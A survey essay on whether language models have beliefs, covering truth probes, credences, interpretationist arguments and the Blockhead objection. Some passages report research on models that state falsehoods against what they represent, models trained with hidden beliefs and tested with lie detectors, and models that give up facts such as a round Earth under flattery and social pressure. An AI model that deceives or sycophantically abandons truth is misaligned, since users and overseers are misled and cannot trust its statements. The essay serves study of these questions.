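Training a system only to predict text may be enough to produce such a mark, because text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. After "Ottawa is in Canada. Canberra is in", a model should put nearly all its probability on "Australia". If the first sentence is instead "Ottawa is in Peru", it should spread its probability over more answers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a simplified transformer that similarly becomes more confident after true statements, and proves that, under certain conditions,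 a linear probe can separate true from false in its activations.

### The missing "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, with fairly impressive results.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023; journal version 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the test on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Each probe used activations from one of three late layers, taken at the end of each statement. When tested on a topic that was not in their training data, the probes for layer 56 of 60 correctly classified 82 percent of statements about scientific facts and 77 percent of statements about companies.

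Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, producing sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The same probes were right 37 percent of the time on negated facts and 46 percent on negated company statements, while guessing would have been right about half the time. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the facts that the test negated, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 57 percent.

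A probe that ignored "not" would have done even worse. If it classified 82 percent of the original statements correctly, it would classify only 18 percent of their negations correctly. So the probes had probably learned a mixture of features that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in negated ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, such as whether a sentence is commonly believed, is easy to verify online, or is both true *and* free of negation. They compare this to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and so mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel. Adding negated sentences to the training data removes the last of these shortcuts, but the others are harder to remove because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also widely believed and easy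 to look up. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and claims about free will or the minimum wage.

A method that Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 avoids labels. It gives a probe pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and asks only for coherent answers. If the probe gives the statement a probability p and the negation a probability q, its loss is

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But a probe can make both terms small just by detecting which sentence contains "not", and the probes Levinstein and Herrmann trained usually did this. In one layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences 0.99 on average and negated ones 0.01, whether or not they were true. Its accuracy was 57 percent, where the lowest possible score is 50.

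More demanding tests of coherence wouldn't solve the problem, because many properties besides truth obey the laws of probability. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1.

### Negation in newer models

Later work mostly measures probes by their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

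Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." They then tested the probes on negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 the AUC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false negated sentences above true ones. In the middle layers the probes handled negated sentences well. The early layers mainly separated true affirmative and false negated sentences from the rest, and a direction that tracked truth regardless of negation emerged only later.

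The choice of layer can't fully explain the older result, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the model than on the probe. That is plausible because LLaMA 30b is an early model. However, the two experiments also used different statements and different kinds of probe.

Including negated sentences in the training data helps too. *Social Priors* (2026) applied a method designed to separate truth from negation to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The resulting direction had an AUC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated sentences. On 200 new statements it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 models, and fine-tuning didn't make it worse. So simple negation is no longer a general obstacle to truth probes, although a probe trained on affirmative sentences in the wrong layer still fails on negated ones.

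Counting remains one. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Likewise, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The arithmetic result may only mean that a small model hasn't worked out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 by the time it reaches the end of the equation, in which case there was no belief to find. That can't fully explain the result for cities. The activations did carry information about whether those statements were true, but not in a form that the first probe could read. (The largest model in these experiments had about 9 billion weights, so bigger ones may do better.)

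A probe can also score almost perfectly on questions in one wording and fail when they are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports this problem for an "honesty direction" rather than an ordinary truth probe. The direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases.

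### When a model says something false

If beliefs are separate from what a model says, a probe should still find them when the model lies. But in ordinary training data, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are usually the same, so a probe could be detecting either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) separates them with a game in which a model must answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. Probes trained on exchanges with allies could still identify the true answer from the middle layers when the model was answering a rival. In later layers their readings were reversed, presumably because they had learned to detect the answer the instructions called for. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth, and the same caution applies to the early failures on negation.

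In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. A second AI system that read the reasoning did best, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest answers, but the experiment gave it an unfair advantage by favouring beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

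### Four conditions on belief

A probe may find a direction in a model's activations that seems to mark the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true. High accuracy alone is not enough to show that this direction represents a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

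**Accuracy.** The direction should mark this statement as true, along with most others that the model is in a position to know. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because they want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and false beliefs rarely would. They don't require accuracy on every subject. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy.

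To be coherent, the method should classify "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as false and "Australia's capital city is Canberra" as true. It should also classify "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as true.

**Uniformity.** The direction that marks the statement about Canberra as true should also mark "Seven is larger than two" as true. Otherwise nobody could use it to find out what the model believes about a subject where the right answers are unknown.

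Researchers can test whether a model uses its internal state for a statement such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" by pushing that state towards "false" and then asking the model where to fly to visit the Australian parliament. If the model stops recommending Canberra, it was probably using that state.

Uniformity is the least convincing as a condition on belief itself. A person's beliefs about faces and about arithmetic are all beliefs, even though they may take quite different forms in the brain. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is pragmatic, and that better tools might let researchers find a pattern in representations that now look piecemeal.

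Whether a model uses the information a probe finds is the hardest condition to test. Researchers know which verb should follow a plural subject, but what a belief should lead a model to write depends on other factors, such as the model's goals. A model trying to mislead a traveller about a country's capital also benefits from knowing the real one. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why this condition matters with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by assuming the opposite of each tip, but these aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to his own forecasts. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers that aren't the model's beliefs.

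*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which bears on both conditions, reports that models have general truth directions and domain-specific ones. The general directions detect truth well across subjects, but changing the specific ones has more effect on what the model writes. One explanation it offers is that a general direction is only a combination of specific ones, and that the specific ones are what affect the output. If so, the representation that best meets the uniformity condition isn't the one that best meets the use condition, and a model might have many local beliefs without any single internal mark for "true".

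### Why the next word's probability isn't confidence

People believe some things more firmly than others. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, so someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. A language model also computes probabilities, but these may not be credences.

However, those probabilities are for tokens. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" 60 percent, "a" 20 percent and "located" 10 percent. The other 40 percent needn't reflect any doubt about Canberra, because the sentence might continue "a planned city" or "located inland". After "The tourist, who knew little about Australia, said that its capital was", the same model might well give "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra".

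Asking a yes-or-no question seems to help. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain why it doesn't help enough. Suppose the question is whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the next token has these probabilities:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 55% |
| "Absolutely" | 15% |
| "Probably" | 12% |
| "No" | 10% |
| Irrelevant words | 8% |

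If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.55. But "Absolutely" means the same thing here, and adding it gives 0.70. By the same reasoning, the credence that Canberra is *not* the capital is 0.10, so the two add up to 0.80 when they should add up to 1. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 gives 0.875, but this ignores "Probably", which also expresses an opinion. If "Probably" counts as a full yes, the result is 82/92, or about 0.89. If it counts as three-quarters of a yes, the result is about 0.86. We can't tell from the model's output which rule is right, and asking "Is it true that Canberra is the capital?" could change all the numbers.

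Keeling and Street also consider asking the question many times and counting the answers. If the model says "yes" in 95 of 100 trials, perhaps its credence is about 0.95. But the count depends on the temperature and on whether the software excludes unlikely tokens. They think the principled choice is to use the temperature from training and exclude no tokens. Even then, they see no reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. In people it often doesn't. Someone who is 60 percent sure it will rain, and has to answer yes or no, will say "yes" every time.

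The third method is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that the number it gives depends partly on chance, since the software might have sampled a different one. This is their weakest argument, because a noisy measurement can still be good.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat every answer as a noisy measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and asked 16 different questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models, and the probability that a model stated in reply to one question provided over 90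 percent of the predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent. They were often more reluctant to act when a decision was framed as a bet, even if the odds made the bet equivalent to another version of the question.

That is good evidence that a capable model's stated confidence is informative about its other answers. It doesn't fully answer Keeling and Street, who use "credence" to mean an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's number summarises a pattern in the answers, and they leave open what inside the model produces that pattern.

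### Logging a system's thoughts

A belief that Canberra is the capital is what philosophers call a propositional attitude. It combines a proposition, that Canberra is the capital, with an attitude, in this case belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to read such attitudes off a system's internal workings. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what the system believes, wants and intends. For a system playing chess, part of the log might amount to this:

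- **Goal:** to win the game.
- **Judgment, with credence 0.8:** moving the queen to f8 will win it.
- **Goal:** to move the queen to f8.
- **Action:** moving the queen to f8.

A list of active concepts, such as "queen", "f8" and "win", would be much less useful, because the same concepts would be active if the system feared that its opponent was about to make the move. Propositions without attitudes aren't enough either, since it matters a great deal whether a system expects a war or is trying to start one. Truth probes don't settle which attitude a model has. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict which statements are true by detecting a model's *desires*, if the model happened to want true things to be true.

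Chalmers takes the idea from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how one could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can record every weight and activation of a model and rerun it as often as they like.

They still lack a method for turning those records into a log, and Chalmers acknowledges the shortcomings of the existing methods. A probe finds only the proposition it was trained to find, and training it requires knowing when that proposition is true. It also isn't clear how to build a probe for goals. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they mostly find concepts, and "Australia" and "hot" can both be active without the model taking Australia to be hot. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this problem with probes that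 pick out names and countries and another that detects which belong together. They can then read off, for example, that the model represents Greg as living in Italy. This works only for a small set of relations chosen beforehand.

Editing a model shows how far its "beliefs" can fall short of human beliefs. In 2022 researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. That looks like a belief guiding action, but other researchers found that a model altered in this way didn't continue the words "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

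A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes includes explicit goals and probabilities. Chalmers worries that it leaves out much of what happens inside the model and can misdescribe the rest. He cites experiments from 2023 in which models gave false explanations of their own answers.

Some obstacles would remain even with perfect tools. A system that believes Canberra is the capital arguably also believes that Canberra is the capital or pigs can fly, and endlessly many similar claims. A log of its attitudes therefore has to be selective, and Chalmers suggests recording only those active at the time, or the most important ones. There is also no complete theory of what gives an inner state its content. If externalism is right, identical models on Earth and Twin Earth would need different entries for "water", though Chalmers thinks that for most purposes the log could use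 "the clear liquid around here" instead.

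## A chatbot's answers and belief attributed from behaviour

We can't read other people's thoughts, so we work out what they believe from what they say and do. Most of us treat chatbots the same way. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the chatbot answers "Canberra". The user objects that it must be Sydney because that is the biggest city. The chatbot replies that Sydney is the biggest, but that the parliament has met in Canberra since 1927. It is natural to say that the chatbot knows the answer. Some philosophers think this is literally true, and that we can tell without looking inside the network.

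### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expect it to act on them. You can also predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven because someone designed it to ring at the time set on its dial, and you can predict from physics alone where it will land if you throw it. But neither method is practical when you play chess against a computer. You do much better by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed your undefended queen.

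Taking the intentional stance towards a chatbot might be only a convenience. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", because this is easier than describing what its weights predispose it to write. Interpretationists go further than this, and Dennett, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), holds that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". This doesn't make a thermometer a believer, because treating it as an instrument explains it at least as well.

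Dennett defended the reality of beliefs by comparing them to other patterns. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, illustrate this with John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, travels diagonally across the grid. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, but "a glider is heading for the corner" is far shorter than a list of every square at every step, and it lets us predict what will happen. For Dennett, this makes the glider a real pattern, and beliefs are real in the same way.

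### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest conclusion in this debate, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Their argument is short:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
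3. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
4. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They think we can simply observe that the first step is true. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, for example, you get some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. You can do this without a theory of what a language is, which linguists still disagree about.

For anyone who doubts this, they add that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and hardly ever think that a refrigerator, for example, has a mind. A vast number of people have used chatbots at length and judge that chatbots answer their questions. On this argument, their judgment is strong evidence, and we should accept it unless something outweighs it.

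Cappelen and Dever also argue that these people mean what they say. Someone who complains that the refrigerator is angry will take it back when challenged and explain that the ice machine keeps turning off, but someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London won't take it back. However, literal, sincere talk of "telling" is weaker evidence of a mind than Cappelen and Dever suggest. A driver who says that a road sign told her to turn left would probably stand by that too, even though she doesn't think the sign believes anything.

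Critics can reject the argument at any of its steps. They can reject the first by saying that ChatGPT only produces text that looks like an answer. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, dispute the step from answering to acting. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can take part in tasks structured by human purposes without having any purposes itself. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be.

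Someone could also accept that ChatGPT answers questions but deny that this takes any knowledge. Cappelen and Dever reply that we could then no longer use exams to find out what students know, and that a chatbot's long run of correct answers would look like a fluke. The point about exams is fair, but a long run of correct answers without knowledge needn't be a fluke. We can explain why a pocket calculator gets its sums right without supposing that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could answer that a calculator doesn't *understand* the question. That seems right, but their argument then depends mostly on its first step, and the two sides were already arguing about whether ChatGPT understands.

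Cappelen and Dever also have to explain ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules and still impressed some of its users. They say the illusion never lasted. In one well-known exchange, a vice-president who didn't realise he was typing to ELIZA complained "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that a better chatbot might just produce a more durable illusion. People readily see pursuit and fear in a film of moving triangles and circles. One theory is that evolution made us too quick to detect agents, since mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than the reverse. Cappelen and Dever can reply that nobody who thinks about it for a minute believes the triangles are afraid, whereas many people still think, after years of use, that chatbots understand them.

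### Games, code and reworded questions

Goldstein and Levinstein work in the opposite direction, starting from existing theories of belief and desire and checking whether language models meet their requirements. Most of these theories require more than an inner state that carries information. Robert Stalnaker's version defines belief and desire together. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief were true. On this view, a chatbot can have beliefs only if it also has fairly stable dispositions to act.

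Most chatbots can act only by producing text. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this rules out belief, since a person who lived entirely through text could surely have beliefs. They cite a 2024 study of models playing games from economics. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. An older version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT with GPT-4 did not, but it asked for less as the responder after a turn as the proposer.

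That looks like adjusting a plan after seeing the game from the other side. However, economists have written a great deal about this game, so the models may have been reproducing how people play it. Coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, are better evidence. They break a large job into parts, test their work and change the plan when a test fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent believes a certain file contains the bug and wants to fix it.

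Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications even here. The user sets the agent's goal, each session typically starts without memories of earlier ones, and several layers of training and instruction influence what the agent does, with no clear ranking among them. The first two seem minor, since an employee who takes on a manager's goal still wants to reach it, and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. The third is more serious, because a set of competing tendencies may not amount to a desire for anything.

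They think the most serious threat is instability. If a small change in the wording of a question makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

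The reply about pleasing the user is riskier than the reply about separate agents, because almost any answer might please somebody. It becomes testable if we can derive definite predictions from the goal. For instance, rewording a question should change the answer when the new wording reveals what the user hopes to hear, but not when it swaps one neutral phrase for another. The reply about separate agents avoids this problem, but it requires each agent to be stable within its own conversation.

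Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is open. They think representationalists, who hold that a belief is an inner representation with the right role, will find it easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Interpretationists have to rely on behaviour, and so far there is much less of it for chatbots than for people.

### Beliefs kept in a file

Keeping a written record for an agent can make it more stable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town called Smallville, which researchers built in 2023 and populated with "language agents". Each agent combines a language model with a file called a memory stream, where the program records the agent's backstory, goals and observations in ordinary sentences. The program then has the model pick out the memories that matter, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day.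 The agent follows the plan but can revise it when something unexpected happens.

One agent's backstory included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. It would be hard to explain what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent of this kind believes or desires something when its memory stream contains a sentence saying that it does. These sentences do what beliefs and desires are supposed to do, since they combine to produce plans, which produce actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that nearly all the leading theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel's view is an exception, because on his view believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious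 experiences. If language agents aren't conscious, they are at best borderline believers on that view.

The proposal is attractive partly because it is easy to test. If someone changed the date of the party in the file, the agent should invite people for the wrong day. It also makes the agent's beliefs less sensitive to the wording of a question, because the agent can consult the same sentence each time. But the file affects behaviour only through the model, which selects the relevant memories, so an agent could have "The party is on Friday" in its file and still tell someone it is on Saturday. When that happens often, the sentence is more like an unread note than a belief. The researchers also wrote the party into the backstory, so a sceptic can say that the model was continuing a story about a person who wanted to give a party.

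### Talking a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how firmly models stick to what they say within a conversation. Some beliefs are so central that people keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them. Very few people, for example, stop believing that the Earth is round after losing an argument with a clever sceptic. Sokol and colleagues looked for similar resistance in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

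Each conversation began with one of five false statements: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat, or that 2 + 2 = 5. The model would reject the statement, and the researchers would then apply pressure without offering any evidence for it. They might get the model to agree that it and the user were friends, and that friends trust each other. Or they might get it to admit that it couldn't personally verify its sources, and then ask how it could be sure of anything.

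They found that models gave up each of the five truths in at least one conversation. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted Barcelona for the sake of the friendship, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o eventually stated that the Earth is flat. Some of the newer models held out longer and resisted tactics that had worked on the older ones.

This is evidence against treating these statements as core beliefs of the models. It is weaker evidence against belief in general, and Sokol and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They searched for conversations that would make the models give way, so their examples don't tell us how often a model would do so with an ordinary user. They also counted a model as giving way if it merely suspended judgment. A philosophy student might concede under questioning that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and still check her change in a shop as carefully as ever. It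 would help to know what the models did next. If a model that had just agreed about Barcelona still sent a tourist to Madrid to see the Spanish parliament, its agreement would look more like politeness than a change of mind.

Other studies that Sokol and colleagues describe had mixed results. Moore and colleagues found that models give fairly consistent answers to reworded or translated versions of simple factual questions, but are less consistent on controversial topics. Wilie and colleagues tested whether models revise their conclusions when new evidence calls for it, and even large models did little better than chance. They sometimes changed an answer too readily and sometimes failed to change it when they should have. Results on preferences are also mixed, since the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments chose less consistently than the most capable ones.

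A believer should change its mind for good reasons and not for bad ones. In 2018 the philosopher Grace Helton argued that a state isn't a belief if the system can't revise it in response to strong contrary evidence. This seems to exclude language models, whose weights stay fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still revise its temporary states during a conversation, for example when a user corrects it. That is a good answer to Helton, but the flat-Earth conversations show that a model can also revise these states for bad reasons.

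### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that was meant to show that no amount of good conversation proves intelligence. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When you type something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins as yours has and prints the next line. Its replies seem witty and well informed, but the machine does no reasoning, and all the intelligence in them came from its programmers.

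Nobody could build Blockhead, because even for conversations of 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, the list would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that Blockhead be possible in principle. If it could behave exactly like a believer without believing anything, then belief can't consist in behaviour alone.

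Some philosophers accept the consequence that inner workings don't matter in this way. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that the right input-output architecture is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. A more cautious interpretationist can say that being interpretable as a believer is sufficient for having beliefs only if certain background facts hold, one of which might be that the system doesn't simply look up its replies. This amendment is sensible, but it gives up the idea that we never need to look inside the system.

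Cappelen and Dever instead say that behaviour is *evidence* of belief, not that belief consists of behaviour. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, you will reasonably conclude that he is the murderer. An innocent man could end up in that position, but that bare possibility is no reason to doubt Jones's guilt. In the same way, the bare possibility of Blockhead is no reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands you. To turn that possibility into a reason for doubt, a critic has to identify what Blockhead lacks and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

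Language models memorise some of their training text, but they also write new text, so Millière and Buckner deny that they are literally Blockheads. Some networks even replace memorised answers with a general method. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the small network trained on addition modulo 113 lost the parts that stored memorised answers once it had learned such a method.

A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on problems close to their training examples and fail on very different ones. Millière and Buckner take this seriously because models have sometimes failed when researchers made trivial changes to familiar problems. For example, a familiar riddle asks whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If you change it to two kilograms of feathers, a system that relies on the original riddle will answer that they weigh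 the same. But interpolation is still quite different from looking up a stored reply. People also reason best about what resembles their experience, so a system that interpolates could have beliefs that it applies badly in unfamiliar cases.

### Trained to talk like believers

Another objection relies on how real language models are trained. People write as they do because they have beliefs. A network trained to continue their writing will write in the same way, and it seems that it would do so whether or not it had beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises several "debunking arguments", its name for attempts to dismiss the idea of minds in language models. This objection is one of them, because it tries to explain the behaviour that suggests belief without assuming that the model has beliefs.

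The objection is about how much the evidence is worth. By Bayes' theorem, hearing a thing answer questions should change the odds that it has beliefs as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(answers | beliefs) / P(answers | no beliefs).

Most objects would be very unlikely to give fluent answers if they had no beliefs. If your refrigerator discussed Australian politics, you would have good reason to wonder whether it had beliefs. But a network trained on trillions of words of human writing might well give fluent answers even if it had none. Such answers could then be nearly as likely without beliefs as with them, in which case they would hardly change the odds that the network has beliefs.

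Our excellent record of detecting minds comes almost entirely from a world in which nothing without a mind could hold a long conversation, so it is little evidence of how well we would do with systems trained on our conversations. This is a better reason than ELIZA to doubt Cappelen and Dever's claim about how well we detect minds.

Contrary to the objection, imitating a believer may be compatible with having beliefs. Keeping track of the facts about Australia, for example, helps in imitating a well-informed person talking about it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's suggestion that beliefs might be useful for predicting tokens, and agrees with them that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". If training produced beliefs as a means of imitating believers, the fact that a chatbot is imitating them would not show that it lacks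 beliefs.

It therefore makes sense to look for behaviour that we wouldn't expect from imitation without belief. A model's statements about its own beliefs are of little use, because the training text is full of people saying "I believe" and "I'm not sure". It is much more informative to see how a system uses a fact that appears nowhere in its training text. Suppose a coding agent is working on a company's private software and discovers that a function called `save()` also deletes old backups. It stops using `save()` in other files, warns the user, and writes a test to catch the problem. It can't have copied this from text about that function, because nobody had written about it.

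A sceptic can say that the agent is still imitating how programmers behave when they find something like this. But to imitate them so thoroughly, it needs an inner state that registers what `save()` does and guides many different actions. On most theories, beliefs play this role. Truth probes are one way to look for such a state. If researchers altered it and the agent's warnings, tests and choice of functions all changed together, the case for belief would be even stronger. The sceptic could then insist that real belief requires something more, such as consciousness, but that would be a different objection, unrelated to training on human text.

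### Who would have the beliefs?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a stubborn tourist who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. For ten minutes the tourist talks about looking forward to seeing the parliament in Sydney. The user then ends the game and asks for the real capital, and the chatbot answers "Canberra". It is not obvious what, if anything, in this exchange has a belief about the capital.

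In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan rejected the idea that the network itself has beliefs, arguing that the bare model doesn't know in any meaningful sense that a person is asking it questions. He thought it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole dialogue system has beliefs, but his answer for a simple question-answering system was still no. In 2024 he gave the example of asking whether a pot is full of water, which a simple chatbot can't check by looking. He then considered models that take in images and can do more than write text, such as retrieving web pages or running code. Many current chatbots can do all of this, so his reason for denying that the simple system has beliefs applies much less to them.

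In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to language models. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour fits having the belief, and the term leaves open whether the belief is genuine. For an interpretationist, there is no difference between a quasi-belief and a genuine one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs. According to Chalmers, we talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its record, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

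*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses a website's shopping cart to explain how something that may sound too insubstantial to believe anything can still be real. The cart is real and keeps your items until you pay, even though computers around the world may take turns running it and no single machine contains it.

Jonathan Birch thinks the companion who seems to be there throughout a chatbot conversation is an illusion, because only the written record carries over from one reply to the next. A data centre in Vancouver might produce one reply, and others in Virginia and Texas might produce the next two. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model have the same dispositions, so switching between them needn't interrupt anything. That seems right for identical copies, though they admit it doesn't help when a company sends different questions to different models.

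Their main reply is that Birch is looking for the beliefs in the wrong place. They think the beliefs belong to the character, the person-like figure the model plays, such as the tourist or the usual helpful assistant. On their view, a character's mind emerges as the user and the model try to predict each other, and isn't inside any network. It is real if we need it to predict how the conversation will go.

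Keeling and Street recognise that this approach could attribute beliefs too widely. When Roberta and Callum play Dungeons & Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard, we can predict a lot by attributing beliefs to the Queen. But there aren't four minds at the table, because Roberta and Callum's own beliefs and intentions explain the game more simply and reliably. Keeling and Street think we can't dispense with a chatbot's character in the same way.

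Whether they are right depends on whether the network has stable beliefs of its own when it isn't playing the tourist. If it does, the tourist is like the Ruthless Queen, and the simplest explanation is that the network believes the capital is Canberra and is pretending otherwise. The experiment with allies and rivals gives this explanation some support, because probes could still find the true answer while the model was giving a false one. If the network has no such beliefs, nothing is pretending, and the character is a more serious candidate for having beliefs.

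The choice also affects how much the instability matters. If a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question in a new conversation, that is a problem for the view that the network has beliefs, but not for Chalmers, who can say that the two conversations involve two different believers. Sokol and colleagues' results are harder for him to explain away, because their models changed their answers within a single conversation.
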